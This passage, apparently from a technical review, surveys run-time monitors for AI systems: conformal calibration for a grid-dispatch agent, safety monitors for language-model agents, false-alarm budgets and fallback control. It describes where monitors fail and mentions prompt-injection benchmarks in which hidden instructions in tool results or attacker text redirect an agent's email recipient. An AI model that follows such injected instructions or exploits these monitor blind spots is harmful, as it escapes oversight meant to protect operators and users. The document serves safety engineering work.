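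The safety filter was as safe as GridAnchor but curtailed 17.3 megawatt-hours more over the 16 days. GridAnchor repaired only 6.4% of its actions, whereas the filter applied the narrowed voltage band at every step. The expert that the dispatcher imitates allows voltages up to 4.6% above nominal, but the filter, which uses GridAnchor's margin, allows only 4.33%. It therefore probably cut generation on many steps when nothing was wrong. The filter's operating cost was about €7,500 higher, and it cannot identify which agent failed.

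In this test, detecting errors before repairing setpoints saved energy and helped with diagnosis, but it did not make the feeder safer than filtering everything. An operator who cares only about the voltage limits could reasonably choose the filter.

### What the conformal layer contributed

All the detectors used the same conformal calibration and Benjamini-Hochberg step. Five of the six basic detectors compared with GridAnchor had false-alarm rates between 5.0% and 5.4%, at a nominal rate of 5%. When the researchers instead set GridAnchor's threshold using its own network's probabilities, the false-alarm rate was 0.00%, which means the threshold was far stricter than intended.

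Calibrating each class separately mattered more than one would guess from the overall false-alarm rate. When Bahi and Masrur pooled all the claims, the overall rate was 5.00%, but the rates for individual classes ranged from 0.6% to 26.0%. With separate calibration, they ranged from 4.8% to 7.7%. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure was also essential. Testing each claim separately at 10% instead would produce about 30 false flags at every step, and it raised the false discovery rate to 0.984.

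The repair margin had the clearest effect on safety. In one run without it, 0.0141% of bus-steps left the band, compared with none in the same run with the margin. Leaving out the second query to the dispatcher caused no violations.

The margin worked only because the researchers calibrated it under realistic conditions. Their first version, based mainly on clean voltage estimates, was 0.17% of nominal voltage and covered the prediction error at only 33.2% of the repaired steps on calibration days. Repairs happen mostly when something has gone wrong and the voltage estimates are worse than usual. The final margin covered the error at 95.6% of repaired steps on the test days, but at only 84.0% during episodes that began with the forecaster or estimator. The 95% guarantee is an average over all repairs and does not hold separately for the hardest ones.

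Calibration also transferred to another feeder, a network with 122 buses. At a nominal rate of 5%, GridAnchor's false-alarm rate there was 5.01% with new calibration data and 5.97% with the old data. Detection did not transfer as well, with an AUPRC of 0.719 compared with 0.788 for a version trained on that feeder.

### From simulated errors to a real feeder

The planted errors may be easier to detect than the mistakes agents make on their own. When Bahi and Masrur also counted the agents' natural errors, GridAnchor's AUPRC fell from 0.846 to 0.457 and the autoencoder's from 0.837 to 0.489. Most of the natural errors were forecasting errors at single buses, few of which threaten the voltage limits. The dispatcher was also far smaller than the language models that utilities are likely to use, and larger models may fail in other ways.

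Planted errors were also very frequent, at about eight episodes a day. GridAnchor flagged roughly a tenth of the steps without planted errors, or about ten a day. If a real feeder had one serious fault a month, GridAnchor would raise about 300 such flags for each fault. This is tolerable if a flag only triggers another query to the dispatcher, but not if every flag goes to a person.

Good results in simulation can also depend on the monitor having an accurate model of the grid. *TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) tested a simpler physics check on grid commands. When the check and the test used the same grid model, the check accepted none of 421 unsafe commands. When actual loads differed from the measured ones by up to 20%, it accepted 5.63% of unsafe commands. When the lines' true capacity was 20% lower than in the model, it accepted 30.09%. GridAnchor's simulated feeder likewise matched the network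 data the monitor used. Outdated network records would therefore probably cause larger prediction errors than the repair margin allows.

Xia (2026) argues in *Agreement Is Not Assurance* that a physics check is not independent of an agent if both rely on the same measurements and records, since bad data can mislead them in the same way. The check should therefore use at least some readings from a separate source.

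The test covered only 16 days. If those days were independent samples of normal operation, seeing no violations would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with violations on up to 17% of days. Bahi and Masrur recommend testing the replacement of flagged inputs on many more days before using it on a real grid. They also suggest combining physics residuals for voltages and setpoints with a tolerance-aware consistency check for forecasts, so that each method checks for the errors it detects best.

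## Monitoring language-model outputs as they are generated

GridAnchor can check the dispatcher's setpoints because each one is a number whose physical effect the monitor can calculate. Most language-model output, such as an answer or a chain of tool calls (an agent's requests to other software), is harder to check because it has no such effect to calculate. The score therefore usually comes from a second model, called a *verifier*, which estimates whether the output so far is correct or harmless. The output also arrives in steps, perhaps three for one task and thirty for the next, and an alarm after the last step may come too late.

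Single steps from an agent's run make poor calibration records. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that each step depends on the earlier ones, and that whether a step was right may depend on how the task ends. Many monitors, like the surgical robot's, therefore use only the most suspicious score from each run. A long run has more chances to produce a suspicious score, but the same is true of the long runs in the calibration records.

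### Outlier tests and conformal risk control

An outlier test needs only normal examples and raises an alarm when an output is unlike them. *Polysemantic Dropout* (2025), for example, flags inputs unlike a specialized language model's training data. Conformal risk control needs outputs labelled safe or unsafe. The engineer chooses a type of error, such as an alarm on a safe run, and the method finds a threshold that keeps the expected rate of that error within a limit.

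Both methods use the same arithmetic for false alarms, ranking a new run among safe ones. The engineer can use the labels to train the verifier and also to limit missed detections, which is impossible without examples of unsafe outputs.

An outlier test misses a fluent error that looks like typical output, such as a sentence of the usual form that gives a transformer's rating as 40 megavolt-amperes instead of 25. Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2025), in *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, treat such errors as a kind of out-of-distribution output and combine several tests to find them. This can work only if at least one of the test scores differs between these errors and correct answers.

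A theoretical result also supports using labelled errors. In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) model the truth as an unknown set of correct statements. They prove that in most cases a detector given only correct examples can't reliably determine whether a model makes errors, however many examples it gets, because an error can look just like a correct statement that hasn't come up yet. With labelled errors, detection becomes possible in every case they consider. This is a worst-case result that assumes an unlimited supply of examples, so it doesn't predict how many errors a real monitor would miss.

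Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *PrefixGuard*, provide a practical comparison on four benchmarks for AI agents. They calibrated every monitor on successful runs, with a 10% limit on false alarms per run. Three of the monitors were outlier tests that had learned only from successful runs:

- LogBERT caught 8% to 15% of failed runs, depending on the benchmark, and raised false alarms on 6% to 10% of successful ones. Random alarms would have done almost as well.
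- DeepLog caught 18% to 56%.
- A test based on reconstruction error caught every failed run on three benchmarks, but on average with only 4% to 8% of the run left.

PrefixGuard, which learned from runs labelled as successes or failures, caught 56% to 93% of failed runs on average. An average of 15% to 39% of the run remained when it raised an alarm, counting failed runs it missed as zero.

A benchmark's success labels can be unsuitable for calibrating a monitor, though. Huang and colleagues checked customer-service runs against five rules for using tools and found that 21 of the 265 runs labeled as successes had broken a rule. A monitor calibrated on those 265 runs would treat some rule-breaking as normal.

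### Stopping at the first unsafe step

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, use conformal risk control in a simple monitor. After each step, a verifier produces a safety signal, which is higher for safer output. The monitor raises an alarm the first time this signal falls below a threshold λ.

To set λ, engineers collect n safe runs and find the share that would raise an alarm at each possible threshold. They choose the largest λ for which

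n/(n + 1) × (share of safe runs with an alarm) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ ε

where ε is the limit on false alarms. If k of the n runs would raise an alarm, the left side equals (k + 1)/(n + 1). This is the formula for a conformal p-value, applied to the lowest signal in each run.

With 99 safe runs and a limit of 10%, nine alarms are allowed because (9 + 1)/100 = 10%, but ten would give 11%. The engineers therefore list the lowest signal from each run and set λ to the tenth-smallest value, say 0.31. If a new run produces the signals 0.92, 0.74, 0.45 and 0.28, the alarm goes off at the fourth step because 0.28 is below λ. The strictest possible limit with 99 runs is 1%, since even zero alarms give (0 + 1)/100.

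This guarantee again holds only on average over calibration sets. For a stronger guarantee, Schirmer and colleagues compute an upper confidence bound on the true false-alarm rate at each threshold and choose the largest λ whose bound is at most ε. With 99 safe runs, a 10% limit and 90% confidence, their bound allows four calibration alarms instead of nine. The average false-alarm rate then falls to about 5%, and the monitor misses more unsafe runs.

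Engineers can also use the formula to limit missed detections. They count the unsafe calibration runs that raise no alarm and choose the smallest λ that meets the limit. But a single threshold usually can't meet strict limits on both missed detections and false alarms. When Schirmer and colleagues set a low limit on missed detections in their mathematics tests, the false-alarm rate was high.

### Tests on mathematics and harmful text

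The mathematics test used step-by-step solutions from two models. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 90% of the problems and Mistral-7B solved 26%. A solution counted as "unsafe" if its final answer was wrong. The verifier was a *process reward model*, which estimates whether each step of a solution is correct. Both versions of the threshold kept false alarms within their limits and, on average, flagged wrong solutions about halfway through.

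Schirmer and colleagues tested harmful-text detection on *red teaming* conversations, in which people try to provoke a model into harmful replies. Llama Guard, a general safety classifier, reassessed the conversation after every turn. False alarms again stayed within their limits, but power levelled off below 80%.

Power was close to 100% on FineHarm, a collection of 29,000 prompts and responses from *From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025). The verifier scored each token (a word or part of a word) as it appeared. It was trained on other examples from the same collection, which probably made the test easier. The prompts were also strong predictors of harmful responses. All but 160 of the 12,837 harmful responses answered a harmful prompt, while fewer than 2% of the responses to harmless prompts were harmful. Because the verifier also receives the prompt, it can classify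 many responses as harmless before the first word. The result therefore shows how well the monitor can perform with an excellent signal, but an unfamiliar kind of harm could be much harder to detect.

### Accumulating evidence within a run

The simple threshold uses only one signal at a time. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, use the whole history of signals instead. After each step, their method estimates how many times as likely this history is in an unsuccessful run as in a successful one. A separate classifier for each step supplies the estimate:

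ratio = (1 − g)/g × π/(1 − π)

Here g is the classifier's probability that the run will succeed, and π is the share of calibration runs that succeeded. If 90% of calibration runs succeeded and the classifier gives the current run a 60% chance of success, the ratio is 0.4/0.6 × 0.9/0.1 = 6.

If the ratios were exact, they would form a martingale on successful runs, and an alarm at 20 would limit false alarms to 5%. Because they are estimates, the false alarm rate can exceed that limit. In Schirmer and colleagues' test with Mistral-7B, this version's false alarm rate exceeded limits of 5% and 10%. A second version takes the largest ratio from each run in a separate set of successful runs and uses these values to set the threshold, so the limit holds with high probability even when the estimates are poor.

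The two research groups disagree about which approach is faster. On the mathematics problems, Schirmer and colleagues found that e-valuator detected more wrong solutions than the simple threshold but took much longer. They measured delay only on the solutions that each monitor caught, so a monitor that catches extra, difficult cases late in the run looks slower. Sadhuka and colleagues found that e-valuator was faster. With a 30% limit, it flagged wrong solutions after an average of 5.5 steps, compared with at least 6.8 for the alternatives, which included a calibrated threshold on the latest signal. The two groups used different models and verifiers, so their results don't establish which approach is generally faster.

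E-valuator may have a clearer advantage when the verifier gives only a few distinct scores. In one question-answering test, the verifier was a language model that wrote its probabilities as text. With the false-alarm rate limited to 40%, the calibrated threshold caught 36% of failures with a 12% false-alarm rate, while e-valuator caught 78% with a 31% false-alarm rate. If many runs share the same lowest score, there may be no threshold that brings the false-alarm rate close to the limit without exceeding it.

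### Choosing the safety signal

A verifier adds computation at every step. A monitor can instead use the probability that the model already assigns to each token as it generates the output. Schirmer and colleagues tested this on Mistral-7B's solutions, using the lowest token probability in each step as the signal.

When false alarms were limited to about 30%, monitors that used the external verifier had more than 90% power, but those that used the model's own probabilities had only about 50%. Random alarms at the same rate would catch 30% of errors. The model's probabilities therefore contain some information about errors, but the model is often just as confident in its wrong steps as in its correct ones.

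A large general-purpose model isn't necessarily a good verifier either. Huang and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V4-Pro, without special training, to predict whether an agent's run would fail within the next three steps. On two of the four benchmarks, it scored an AUPRC of 0.08 and 0.11 on a sample of 200 partial runs, close to the 0.09 and 0.07 expected from random guessing. PrefixGuard, a small network trained on labelled runs, scored 0.59 and 0.56.

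The signal can also vary by step. A verifier may be less certain early in a run, when there is little to judge, and a single threshold would then produce most of its false alarms in those early steps. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) addresses this in robots with a threshold that changes over time, calibrated so that the limit on false alarms still applies to the whole run.

### How far these limits are from a control room's

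A 30% false-alarm limit is far too loose for a control room. The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), a guide for process plants, sets a target of about one alarm per ten minutes for each operator console and rates more than two as poor. The target comes to about 144 alarms a day from all instruments combined.

Suppose a language-model assistant completes 1,000 safe tasks a day. A 30% limit on false alarms permits 300 a day, twice the console's allowance. Even a 5% limit permits 50. If an operator needs about ten minutes to deal with each alarm, as the guide assumes, those 50 would take more than eight hours.

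Reducing this to one false alarm a day requires lowering the limit from 30% to 0.1%. The basic version of risk control then needs at least 999 safe runs for calibration, and a guarantee with 95% confidence needs 2,995. The monitor may also catch far fewer unsafe outputs. The lowest limit in Schirmer and colleagues' comparison of signals was 5%, so their results don't show how many it would catch at 0.1%.

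### What counts as one false alarm

A false-alarm limit means little unless the operator specifies what it applies to, such as each token or each full response. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) calculates that a 5% chance of a false alarm at each opportunity becomes a 40% chance over ten independent opportunities. Checking every token makes the problem worse because each response offers many more opportunities. Harmless responses in FineHarm average about 216 words. If each word had an independent 0.1% chance of triggering a false alarm, about 19% of responses of that length would trigger at least one.

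The limit should apply to whatever unit an alarm interrupts. That means replies if the alarm cuts off a reply, and tasks, including any retries, if it stops an agent's task or calls a person to review it. Schirmer and colleagues' limits apply to whole solutions, responses and conversations, but an agent may produce several of these in one task.

Gao tested monitors that read a language model's internal signals. One test used AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides malicious instructions in the results of an agent's tool calls. Before the agent's next action, the monitor had to predict whether the agent would carry out those instructions. Gao grouped ten attempts at the same task into one case, to represent a system that retries, and limited the share of cases in which any safe attempt raised an alarm.

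One monitor had an AUROC of 0.92 across individual attempts. But when false alarms were limited to 5% of cases, it detected none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt. Two other monitors, set to a 10% limit, had false-alarm rates of 18.7% and 20.0%, probably because the test cases differed from the calibration cases. The test was demanding because each case included ten attempts, and these figures don't apply to an agent that tries each task only once.

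The number of independent units also limits what engineers can guarantee. Limiting the false-alarm rate to 5% with 95% confidence requires at least 59 safe units, however many steps each one contains. In a test of agents that use business software in a browser, Gao had only 23 and therefore set no threshold. A monitor without a threshold raises no alarms at all, so its false-alarm rate alone could look perfect.

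Internal signals did help in other tests. On prompts about high-stakes situations, adding them to a text-based monitor raised detection from 38% to 64% at the 5% limit.

Even with a limit on errors over whole runs, an operator may not know how many alarms to expect. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) considers agents that produce a set of plausible answers at each step, and limits the chance that any set in the run omits the correct answer. Nobody can observe such an omission during the run, because the correct answers are unknown. The agent therefore needs a separate rule for when to ask for help, such as whenever a set doesn't contain exactly one answer. The rate of these requests can differ greatly from the error rate in the guarantee.

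### Rare but dangerous parts of a tool call

An average can also hide danger within a single action. If an agent reads a web page and then sends an email, the page may reasonably influence the body of the email but should never determine the recipient. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) uses conformal risk control to limit how often an attacker's text gets into fields like the recipient undetected. This limits missed detections rather than false alarms.

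In their data, about 12% of fields were "targets", such as recipients, that determine where an action goes. If engineers limit undetected violations to 1% of all fields, and all of those violations fall on targets, then about 8% of targets can carry an attacker's value. On one benchmark with a 10% limit, undetected violations made up only 2.9% of all fields, but the monitor let through every attacked target.

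Mondrian calibration solves this by setting a separate threshold and limit for each role. Rahman and colleagues had between 145 and 531 calibration records of targets for each model, enough to support a 1% limit. They had at most 22 records of credentials, such as passwords, which was too few for a separate 1% limit, so they pooled these with other high-risk fields. Under the stricter 1% limit on targets, violations stayed at or below 0.3%, but the agents scored only 9% to 15% on the paper's measure of useful work.

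### When risk control cannot certify the outputs

Operators may care most about the error rate among the outputs that the monitor accepts. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, shows that some targets for this rate are out of reach unless the monitor withholds many outputs. If a model is wrong on a share μ of its outputs and the target is a lower rate α, the monitor must withhold at least

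(μ − α)/(1 − α)

of all outputs. To see why, imagine a perfect verifier that withholds only wrong answers. If 24 of 100 answers are wrong and the target is 10%, withholding 14 leaves 10 wrong answers among 86, which is still 11.6%. The monitor has to withhold about 15.6% of outputs to reach the target. For a model that is wrong 42% of the time, the minimum is 35.6%. Real verifiers also withhold correct answers, so they need to withhold more.

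Kotte tested six open-weight models on eight datasets, with tasks such as answering questions and extracting names from text. A method certifies a combination of model, dataset, signal and target if it finds a threshold that keeps the error rate of accepted outputs within the target with 90% confidence. At strict targets, the best of three methods certified only 80 of 716 combinations.

Thresholds also transferred badly between datasets. When Kotte calibrated on one dataset and tested on another, the error rate exceeded the target in 14 of 16 cases. Adaptive conformal inference, which adjusts the threshold as outputs arrive, also failed in 14 cases at each of seven step sizes. A more conservative monitor, which received the correct answer after every output, certified none of the 16 cases.

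Before building a monitor, engineers can estimate μ from a sample of labelled tasks that resemble the work the model will do. If μ is far above the target, they need a more accurate model or an easier task, because even a perfect verifier would have to withhold a large share of the outputs.

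## From alarm to operator or fallback control

When a monitor withholds an output, the equipment still needs an instruction. The instruction can come from a second query to the model, a fallback controller or a person, but it must take effect before the fault does harm.

### The time budget

A response is fast enough only if

detection delay in outputs × sampling interval + computation time + decision time + time to reach a safe state < time before harm

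The sampling interval is the time between outputs. Decision time is how long a program or a person takes to choose a response.

Two examples, with partly assumed figures, show how much the time budget varies. In the faster one, a car is travelling at 90 kilometres per hour towards a stopped vehicle 80 metres ahead when the network that estimates distances starts to fail. Braking at 8 metres per second squared from 25 metres per second, the car needs 25²/(2 × 8) = 39 metres to stop. The brakes must therefore act within the first 41 metres, or 1.6 seconds.

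In the slow case, the dispatcher on the simulated feeder charges the batteries slightly too slowly from noon, so they will run out during the evening peak at 6 p.m. Making up the shortfall takes two hours, so the correction has to start by 4 p.m.

| | Car | Grid dispatch |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling interval | 0.05 s | 15 min |
| Detection delay | 0.6–1.05 s (12–21 frames) | 3.6 h (14–15 setpoints) |
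| Computation time | 0.02 s | 0.01 s |
| Decision time | none (automatic) | 10 min (operator) |
| Time for the response to take hold | 0.2 s | negligible |
| Total | 0.8–1.3 s | 3.8 h |
| Last moment to act | 1.6 s | 4 h |

The car's detection delay comes from Cai and Koutsoukos's simulated drives. The grid's detection delay is a leading-order approximation for a shift of 1.2 standard deviations, at a rate of about one false alarm a year.

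The driver has no time to decide. Even with the shortest detection delay, if the driver needed 1.5 seconds to take over, the car would hit the obstacle at about 60 kilometres per hour. The grid operator has just enough time to decide. With the stricter threshold for a ten-year service life, the detection delay would be about six hours, and the alarm would come too late.

Sometimes the person cannot respond at all. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes an F-16 student pilot who passed out in a hard turn. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds while the instructor shouted over the radio. An automatic system, Auto GCAS, then levelled the wings and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

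### Matching responses to thresholds

A monitor doesn't have to treat every alarm alike. Cheap responses can have loose thresholds, while disruptive ones need stronger evidence. For the feeder's 35,040 setpoints a year, a scheme might look like this:

| Response | Alarm threshold | Expected false alarms a year |
|---|---|---|
| Log the output | p ≤ 0.05 | 1,752 |
| Ask the dispatcher again | p ≤ 0.01 | 350 |
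| Hold the last accepted setpoint | p ≤ 0.005 | 175 |
| Switch to a fallback | p ≤ 0.001 | 35 |
| Call a person | Shiryaev-Roberts total of 35,040 | about 1 at most |

The right thresholds depend on costs. A response is worthwhile if the share of alarms that are real exceeds the cost of the response divided by the cost of the harm it prevents. Suppose an hour on the fallback wastes €100 of wind power but prevents €100,000 of damage when the fault is real. Switching is then worthwhile if more than one alarm in 1,000 is real. A much higher false discovery rate is therefore acceptable for a cheap fallback than for an alarm that wakes an engineer.

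Asking the dispatcher again after an alarm can increase the chance that a faulty setpoint gets past the monitor. Suppose the monitor catches 80% of faulty setpoints, and the dispatcer gets two more tries after its first answer fails. If all its answers are faulty but vary independently, the chance that at least one gets through rises from 20% to 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. If the answers don't vary, asking again achieves nothing. Engineers should therefore limit retries and then switch to a different response, as GridAnchor does when it repairs the setpoint after one failed retry.

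Holding the last value is safe only while conditions stay similar. Charging at full power may suit the feeder at noon but overload it by evening, so a held setpoint needs an expiry time.

Alerting an operator works only if the operator knows what to do. The British safety regulator HSE states in *Why is alarm management an issue?* that every alarm should have a defined response and leave operators enough time to carry it out. An alarm that reads "output unusual, p = 0.001" does not satisfy this principle unless a procedure specifies what to check and which controller to use in the meantime.

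### Run-time assurance

Automatic fallback usually follows a design called *run-time assurance*. An advanced controller, such as a neural network, runs the equipment while a monitor checks that its operation is still safe. In the *Simplex* version, the monitor switches to a simpler, verified controller when operation is no longer safe. In *shielding*, the advanced controller keeps control and the monitor changes only its unsafe actions, as the safety filter does in the grid study.

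*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that the fallback only has to keep the system safe or make it safe again, so it doesn't have to do the same job as the advanced controller. *Certified Control* (2021) gives the example of the Boeing 777, in which a complex controller flies the aircraft and a second one, based on the control laws of the older 747, keeps it within the limits of that simpler design.

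Deciding when to switch is difficult. Hobbs and colleagues count a state as safe only if the system can stay within its limits from then on. At 90 kilometres per hour, the car in the example is safe 50 metres from the obstacle but not at 30 metres, even though it has not yet hit anything. Engineers can work out the set of safe states in advance, but this becomes intractable for complex systems. Alternatively, the monitor can simulate the fallback from the current state at every step and switch while the fallback can still keep the system safe. Longer simulations are more sensitive to noise and model errors.

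This calculation doesn't depend on how the AI works or whether its output is unusual. A conformal p-value cannot replace it, because the p-value doesn't indicate whether the fallback could still succeed. But the calculation needs a correct model and correct measurements, and an outlier alarm can give early warning that one of them is wrong.

Switching late reduces unnecessary interventions. In a 1995 study for Auto GCAS, pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they felt they had to. The designers concluded that an automatic recovery is not a nuisance if it starts less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) reports similar timing in a simulated microgrid, where the monitor took control from a neural network only shortly before a violation became unavoidable.

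### When switching causes harm

If the monitor switches too late, the fallback may be unable to recover. To prevent this, engineers restrict the AI to states from which they have proved the fallback works, but a cautious proof can cover only a small set of states. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) enlarges this set for a mobile robot by switching among several trusted controllers.

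The system can also *chatter*, switching rapidly between controllers. Hobbs and colleagues warn that this can wear out actuators and interrupt other components. One remedy is to latch the fallback, keeping it in control until a separate release condition is met, such as an operator's approval. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) note that in the traditional design the fallback keeps control forever. Their *Neural Simplex Architecture* instead returns control to the neural network when conditions allow, and retrains the network on the situations that caused the switch.

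A manoeuvre that is normally safe can be dangerous in the wrong context. The requirements for Auto GCAS put "do no harm" first, "do not interfere" second and preventing collisions third. The system stays off during landings and aerial refuelling, and whenever a subsystem it relies on has failed. If it stayed on with a faulty navigation system, it might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground.

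Even stopping can be harmful. Campbell (2026), in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, reports that several driverless taxis caused traffic jams during a November storm because they could not get through flooded streets. A power grid has no equivalent of parking at the roadside. A fallback that cut all wind and solar output at once could turn a high voltage into a low one.

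### How many alarms an operator can handle

Process plants have decades of experience with too many alarms. Their main benchmarks come from the standards ISA-18.2 and IEC 62682 and from the guide known as EEMUA 191, whose fourth edition is EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024). Besides the target of about one alarm per ten minutes for each console, the IChemE Safety Centre lists these:

- An *alarm flood* starts when an operator gets more than ten alarms in ten minutes, and ends when the rate drops below five.
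- The alarm system should spend less than 1% of the time in flood.
- About 80% of alarms should have low priority, 15% medium and 5% high.

According to the trade magazine Chemical Engineering, all three documents give 12 alarms an hour, or 288 a day, as the most an operator can manage over the long term.

Plants have often missed these targets. Reising and Montgomery (2005), in *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance*, collected data from 37 operator consoles, mostly in North America. About a third met the target for the average rate, and the mean across all consoles was 2.3 alarms per ten minutes. Twenty-four consoles received more than 100 alarms in ten minutes at least once. The figures are old. Companies tended to submit their better consoles, but the data also included plant upsets, which raise the average.

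Alarm floods matter because operators need time to respond to each alarm. Reising and Montgomery cite simulator recordings in which operators took about 49 seconds to respond to one alarm during an upset. At that rate, a hundred alarms would take well over an hour. Before the 1994 explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, staff faced a barrage of alarms for five hours. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* lists the excessive number of alarms among the factors that made their response less effective.

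Operators can also learn to ignore alarms that come much less often. HPOG, a human-factors group in the oil and gas industry, describes an Australian gas plant where explosions killed two people in 1998. Investigators found that operators routinely ignored alarms, which came 300 to 400 times a day. If they all went to one console, that would be two to three every ten minutes, close to the average Reising and Montgomery measured elsewhere.

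These benchmarks can be used to estimate roughly how many false alarms one AI monitor may raise. The target allows 144 alarms a day per console, and 5% of them, or about seven, should have high priority. Suppose the operator oversees 20 AI monitors, and their false alarms together may take up a tenth of the high-priority allowance. Each monitor can then raise 0.036 false alarms a day, or about one every 28 days.

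On the feeder, with 96 setpoints a day, this means an alarm threshold of about 0.0004 and at least 2,700 calibration records. At one output per second, the monitor would have to accumulate evidence over many outputs instead. The limit applies only to alarms that reach the operator, so logged outputs and automatic retries can be far more frequent.

A monitor that takes control may need an even lower false-alarm rate. During the development of Auto GCAS, one pilot thought that a single false "fly-up", a recovery with no ground collision to avoid, would probably make pilots switch the system off.

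### When every monitor asks for help at once

A limit on the average false alarm rate doesn't prevent alarm floods. If 20 independent monitors each raise one false alarm every 28 days, more than ten alarms within the same ten minutes is practically impossible. But monitors that share a weather feed or network model can all react to the same fault. Twenty simultaneous alarms would be a flood, and an operator who spends 49 seconds on each would need about 16 minutes to get through them.

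On December 20, 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that they may proceed. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the taxis crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a surge in confirmation requests created a backlog.

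Waymo (2026) gave California's utilities regulator more detail. Requests rose well above normal at about 5 p.m., and some cars waited at intersections for an answer, adding to the congestion. The company suspended rides at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. Not all of these stops involved dark signals, and over 96% ended with the car driving on by itself.

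Each request was reasonable on its own, but the procedure assumed that requests would be spread out. Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden increases in such requests and a way to mark a blackout area so that cars there send fewer requests. Operators of AI monitors could merge alarms with a common cause into one. They should also plan what each component does if no operator responds.

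### Predicting danger instead of oddity

Some alarms never need to reach a person because the unusual output does no harm. Two studies from 2025 therefore predict danger directly.

In *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025) begin by showing the difference between unusual and unsafe behavior with a simulated cart that balances a pole. They trained a neural network to control the cart, then changed the gravity and the pole's length and mass. In many of these settings, the cart moved very differently than it had in training, but the pole stayed within 12 degrees of vertical and the cart stayed on its track. An outlier monitor would have raised alarms even though the controller was working well.

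Their own monitor works in five steps:

1. A neural network predicts the next five positions of a vehicle from the last five.
2. The monitor finds the smallest predicted distance to any obstacle and subtracts the required minimum. A positive result means the vehicle should stay safe.
3. It compares this result with a conformal margin based on recent prediction errors, and raises an alarm if the result is smaller.
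4. Five steps later, when the true distances are known, it updates the margin by adaptive conformal inference, with a target of 10% errors.
5. It saves badly predicted cases, which engineers use to train additional predictors. The monitor then chooses the predictor that best fits the current conditions.

Lin and colleagues tested this on a small simulated race car in a hallway, with some of its laser distance readings missing or noisy, and on a simulated race track with more cars than in training. These are averages over ten trials:

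| Setting | Monitor | Violations predicted | Warning (steps, at most 5) | Alarms that were real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway, familiar | Adaptive margin | 90% | 4.5 | 56% |
| Hallway, five readings missing | Adaptive margin | 56% | 3.1 | 92% |
| Hallway, five readings missing | Adaptive margin and retraining | 94% | 4.8 | 76% |
| Track, five other cars | Adaptive margin | 97% | 4.9 | 54% |
| Track, five other cars | Adaptive margin and retraining | 98% | 4.9 | 59% |

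When readings were missing, the monitor reached the high detection rate only after retraining on that kind of fault. A vehicle encountering the fault for the first time would have the monitor without that retraining, which had a detection rate of 56%. The monitor also received perfect information about the vehicle's state and surroundings, which a real car lacks.

The guarantee is also weak over short periods. It limits the margin's average failure rate over time. With the study's settings, it allows the margin to fail on about 20% of the steps in a 200-step run, and those failures could all come just before a crash.

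*Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (Feldman, Harp and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that warns test pilots when to abort a manoeuvre. Test pilots fly aircraft whose exact behaviour is still uncertain, so a manoeuvre can become unsafe unexpectedly. In the simulated test, the pilot pushes the rudder one way for a second, then the other way for another. The flight becomes unsafe if the sideways acceleration reaches 0.5 g, half the acceleration of gravity.

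The researchers simulated aircraft with random properties until they had 50 unsafe flights. A linear model uses the last three readings, taken 0.05 seconds apart, to predict the aircraft's state 0.25 seconds ahead. The score is the prediction's squared distance to the nearest unsafe example minus its squared distance to the nearest safe one, so a low score means danger.

The calibration ranks new scores among unsafe examples instead of normal ones, as is usual, which limits the rate of missed warnings but not of false alarms. For a 10% limit, it sets the threshold at the 46th-lowest of the 50 unsafe scores, because 51 × 0.9 rounds up to 46. A score at or below the threshold triggers a warning. With 50 unsafe flights, the strictest possible limit is 1/51, or about 2%.

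Feldman and colleagues built the monitor from ten sets of unsafe flights and tested it on 500 flights. The share of missed warnings stayed within the limit. The monitor also left more safe flights undisturbed than every alternative except one, which used predicted sideways acceleration as its score. If engineers know the dangerous quantity and can predict it, they may not need a more general score.

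The warning gives a pilot a quarter of a second, which is about how long it takes just to react, and the aircraft then needs time to respond. An automatic abort would suit this warning better, unless the model can predict further ahead. The guarantee assumes that the real aircraft behaves like one of the simulated ones, and the study included no real flights.

### Combining the two alarms

Acting on an outlier alarm only if the other monitor also predicts danger filters out many harmless alarms, but it relies on that prediction in unfamiliar conditions, when a prediction of "no danger" is weak evidence. In Lin and colleagues' hallway experiment, the detection rate of the monitor without retraining fell from 90% to 56% when readings went missing.

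If two monitors each miss 10% of dangerous faults, a system that acts only when both raise an alarm can miss up to 20%. Acting on either alarm misses at most 10%, but the false-alarm rate can be as high as the sum of the two monitors' rates, for example 0.2% if each has a rate of 0.1%. Acting on either alarm is usually the better choice when the fallback is automatic and switching to it unnecessarily causes little disruption.

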